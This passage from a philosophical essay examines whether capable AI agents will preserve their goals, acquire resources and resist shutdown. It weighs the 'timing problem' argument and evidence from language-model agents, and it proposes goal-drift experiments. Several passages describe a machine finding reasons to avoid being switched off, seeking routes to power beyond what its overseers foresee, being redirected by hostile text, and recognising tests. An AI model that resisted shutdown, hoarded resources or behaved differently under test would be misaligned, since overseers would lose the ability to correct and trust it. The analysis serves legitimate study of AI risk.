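Keeping one's goals is on Bostrom's list, and Gallow's second bias supports it. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that a rational agent need not protect its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Proponents of instrumental convergence rely only on the first, because they want their conclusion to apply to agents with any ends at all. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

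1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. As long as the agent still has a goal, it has not yet failed to achieve that goal by giving it up.
3. Once it has given the goal up, the goal is no longer one it has, so means-rationality no longer requires it to take the means.
4. Giving up the goal could violate means-rationality only by causing such a failure while the agent still has the goal.

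It follows that an agent can abandon a goal without being means-irrational at any moment.

Suppose a machine has the goal of compiling a dictionary, which will take until tomorrow evening. It will lose this goal overnight unless it presses a button tonight. It doesn't press the button, so tomorrow it no longer has the goal and there is no dictionary.

The natural reply is to reject the fourth premise and hold that the machine went wrong tonight. It still wanted the dictionary and knew it would not exist unless it pressed the button. If the dictionary is worth 10 to the machine and the effort of pressing the button subtracts 1, pressing is worth 9 and not pressing is worth 0. Keeping the goal was also a necessary means to achieving it, so the machine violated the first premise's requirement before it lost the goal.

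A woman who wants her children to inherit her house but never gets round to writing a will has clearly failed to take the means to something she wanted, even though she is dead and has no goals by the time the house goes to someone else. This case counts against the defence of the timing problem that a failure counts only if the agent still has the goal when the failure comes. A defender could reply that the woman, unlike the machine, never abandoned her goal. That is a real difference, but it is hard to see why it should excuse the machine, which knew tonight what would happen.

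The reply is strongest for an agent, like Tarsney's, that judges the whole future by its present utility function. Such an agent protects its goals unless changing them would better serve its present goals. Gallow gives an example in which an agent, Sia, should let her desires change. She wants only to have the left of two buttons pressed, but pressing it makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes her want to press the left.

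Another kind of agent might judge each period by the goals it has during that period. It would have no special reason to keep its present goals, and might even prefer to acquire goals that are easier to satisfy. Both kinds could be very good at finding means to their goals, so we cannot tell from a theory of means alone which kind a particular machine will be.

Means-end coherence is one norm on planning over time that might settle the question. On a common reading, the machine could satisfy it tonight in any of three ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an incoherent agent can intend the means, drop the end or give up the belief that the means are necessary. Critics object that these are not equally rational, and giving up the belief seems worse than the other two. Even if they are right, the machine could still drop the dictionary, as Southan, Ward and Semler would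 allow.

Tenenbaum and Brunero also disagree about when the requirement begins. Tenenbaum thinks it arises from intentional action, so a machine that has not started on the dictionary may not yet be subject to it. Brunero objects that someone can be instrumentally irrational about an intention before doing anything to carry it out. On Brunero's view, the machine must choose tonight between pressing the button and giving up its intention.

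Bratman's norm against dropping an intention whose grounds still seem adequate would do more, since it would protect the machine's plan to finish the letter M tomorrow, which rests on its wish for a dictionary. The norm may not protect the wish itself, because a final goal drawn at random has no grounds. Ferrero's demand to keep intentions applies when deliberation is scarce, so it would not apply to an unbounded optimiser.

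So the norms that might justify predicting that agents will preserve their goals fit limited agents better than the superintelligent ones Bostrom had in mind. For an unbounded optimiser, the prediction holds only if the optimiser judges the future by its present goals, and in that case no further norm is needed.

### What a limited planner would do

A capable machine that plans with limited computation would probably still acquire resources, because it cannot list everything it might need. The courier keeps her tank a quarter full for the same reason. This argument does not depend on the theorems about random goals. Keeping reserves can become a standing sub-goal because they helped with many past tasks, and it can persist in a task where they are useless. A limited planner might therefore gather more than an unbounded optimiser with the same goal, which would give up the reserve as soon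 as it was no longer useful.

But a limited planner may also stop sooner. If it refills its reserves to a set level, it has no reason to take over the filling station. Its reserves might still grow over time, like the courier's, so a designer would want to know both the current level and what makes the planner revise it.

Predictions of elaborate schemes depend more heavily on the assumption of unlimited computation. An unbounded optimiser finds every route to power that its information allows, including routes that no person would think of. A limited planner considers the options that its plans and habits bring up, and a filter may exclude the rest. These limits make its behaviour more predictable in familiar settings, but they offer little protection if the machine searches much further than the people watching it, or if its filter lets through a dangerous option because it fits the current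 plan.

A machine with a long task needs little search to find a reason to preserve itself, since it will not finish if someone switches it off. Whether it acts on that reason depends on what resistance would involve and on what it has already decided, such as to accept shutdown. A stable commitment to accept shutdown could keep the machine from comparing shutdown with the alternatives at all, but it would be less secure in a machine that reconsiders every decision at every step.

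The prediction that the machine will carefully protect its final goals weakens most. The courier kept hurrying to cross the river after a second bridge had removed the reason to hurry, and a machine that stores its sub-goals without their purposes could likewise keep pursuing them after they stop serving its original goal. The original goal would then have little influence on what the machine did, even though the machine had never decided to give it up. The timing problem is about deliberate abandonment, so it doesn't cover this case.

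### Evidence from language-model agents

Current agents built on language models look more like limited planners than like AIXI. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts them with older autonomous systems, which carry out rules a developer has fixed in advance, as when a spacecraft follows a mission plan with prepared branches for emergencies. A language-model agent gets a goal in ordinary language and works out a course of action as it goes, using its observations, its memory and whatever tools it has. It starts with something closer to a partial plan than a complete strategy.

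Foster lists recurring failures of these agents, including runaway use of resources and behaviour redirected by hostile text. A simpler explanation for the runaway use is that the agent has no good rule for stopping, though it could look like the pursuit of resources that Bostrom predicted. Foster notes that ordinary computer processes have no way to weigh the value of continuing, because their limits come from outside. The redirected behaviour is some evidence against reliable goal preservation, since the agent starts serving someone else's aim after reading a message. But the agent may have mistaken the message for an instruction from its user, in which case it was still trying to do what its user wanted.

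Paglieri and colleagues found that language models also manage computation badly on long tasks, and Fan and colleagues found the same in exams where the questions share one computation budget. A good optimiser with limited computation would use more of it on the questions where it helped most, whereas an unbounded optimiser would have no budget to divide.

Success on long tasks is also weak evidence of optimisation, because an agent can get better at them just by making fewer mistakes. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99 and one mistake ruins the task. It can then complete tasks of about 69 steps half the time. If the probability rises to 0.999, it can complete tasks of about 693 steps half the time, yet it may not search any further ahead or compare any more options than before.

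Tests of goal drift, the gradual departure from an assigned goal over a long run, are similarly hard to interpret. Researchers can give an agent a goal, expose it to competing demands and record how far its later actions still serve the goal. Suppose the agent begins by buying only from low-emission firms, as instructed, but after 200 steps buys whatever is most profitable. It may have lost track of the instruction, reconsidered it, copied the pattern of its own recent purchases or preferred profit all along. If it had kept buying from low-emission firms, the result would be just as ambiguous, because the agent could be protecting its goal or simply repeating its earlier purchases.

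Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by varying the agent's circumstances. For example, they could adapt the devaluation test by telling the agent halfway through that its purchases no longer affect emissions. An agent that keeps paying extra to buy from low-emission firms is probably following a stored rule, while one that stops at once is keeping track of the rule's purpose. Offering the agent an easy way to make its instructions permanent would test goal preservation more directly, though an agent that had read about such experiments might recognise the test.
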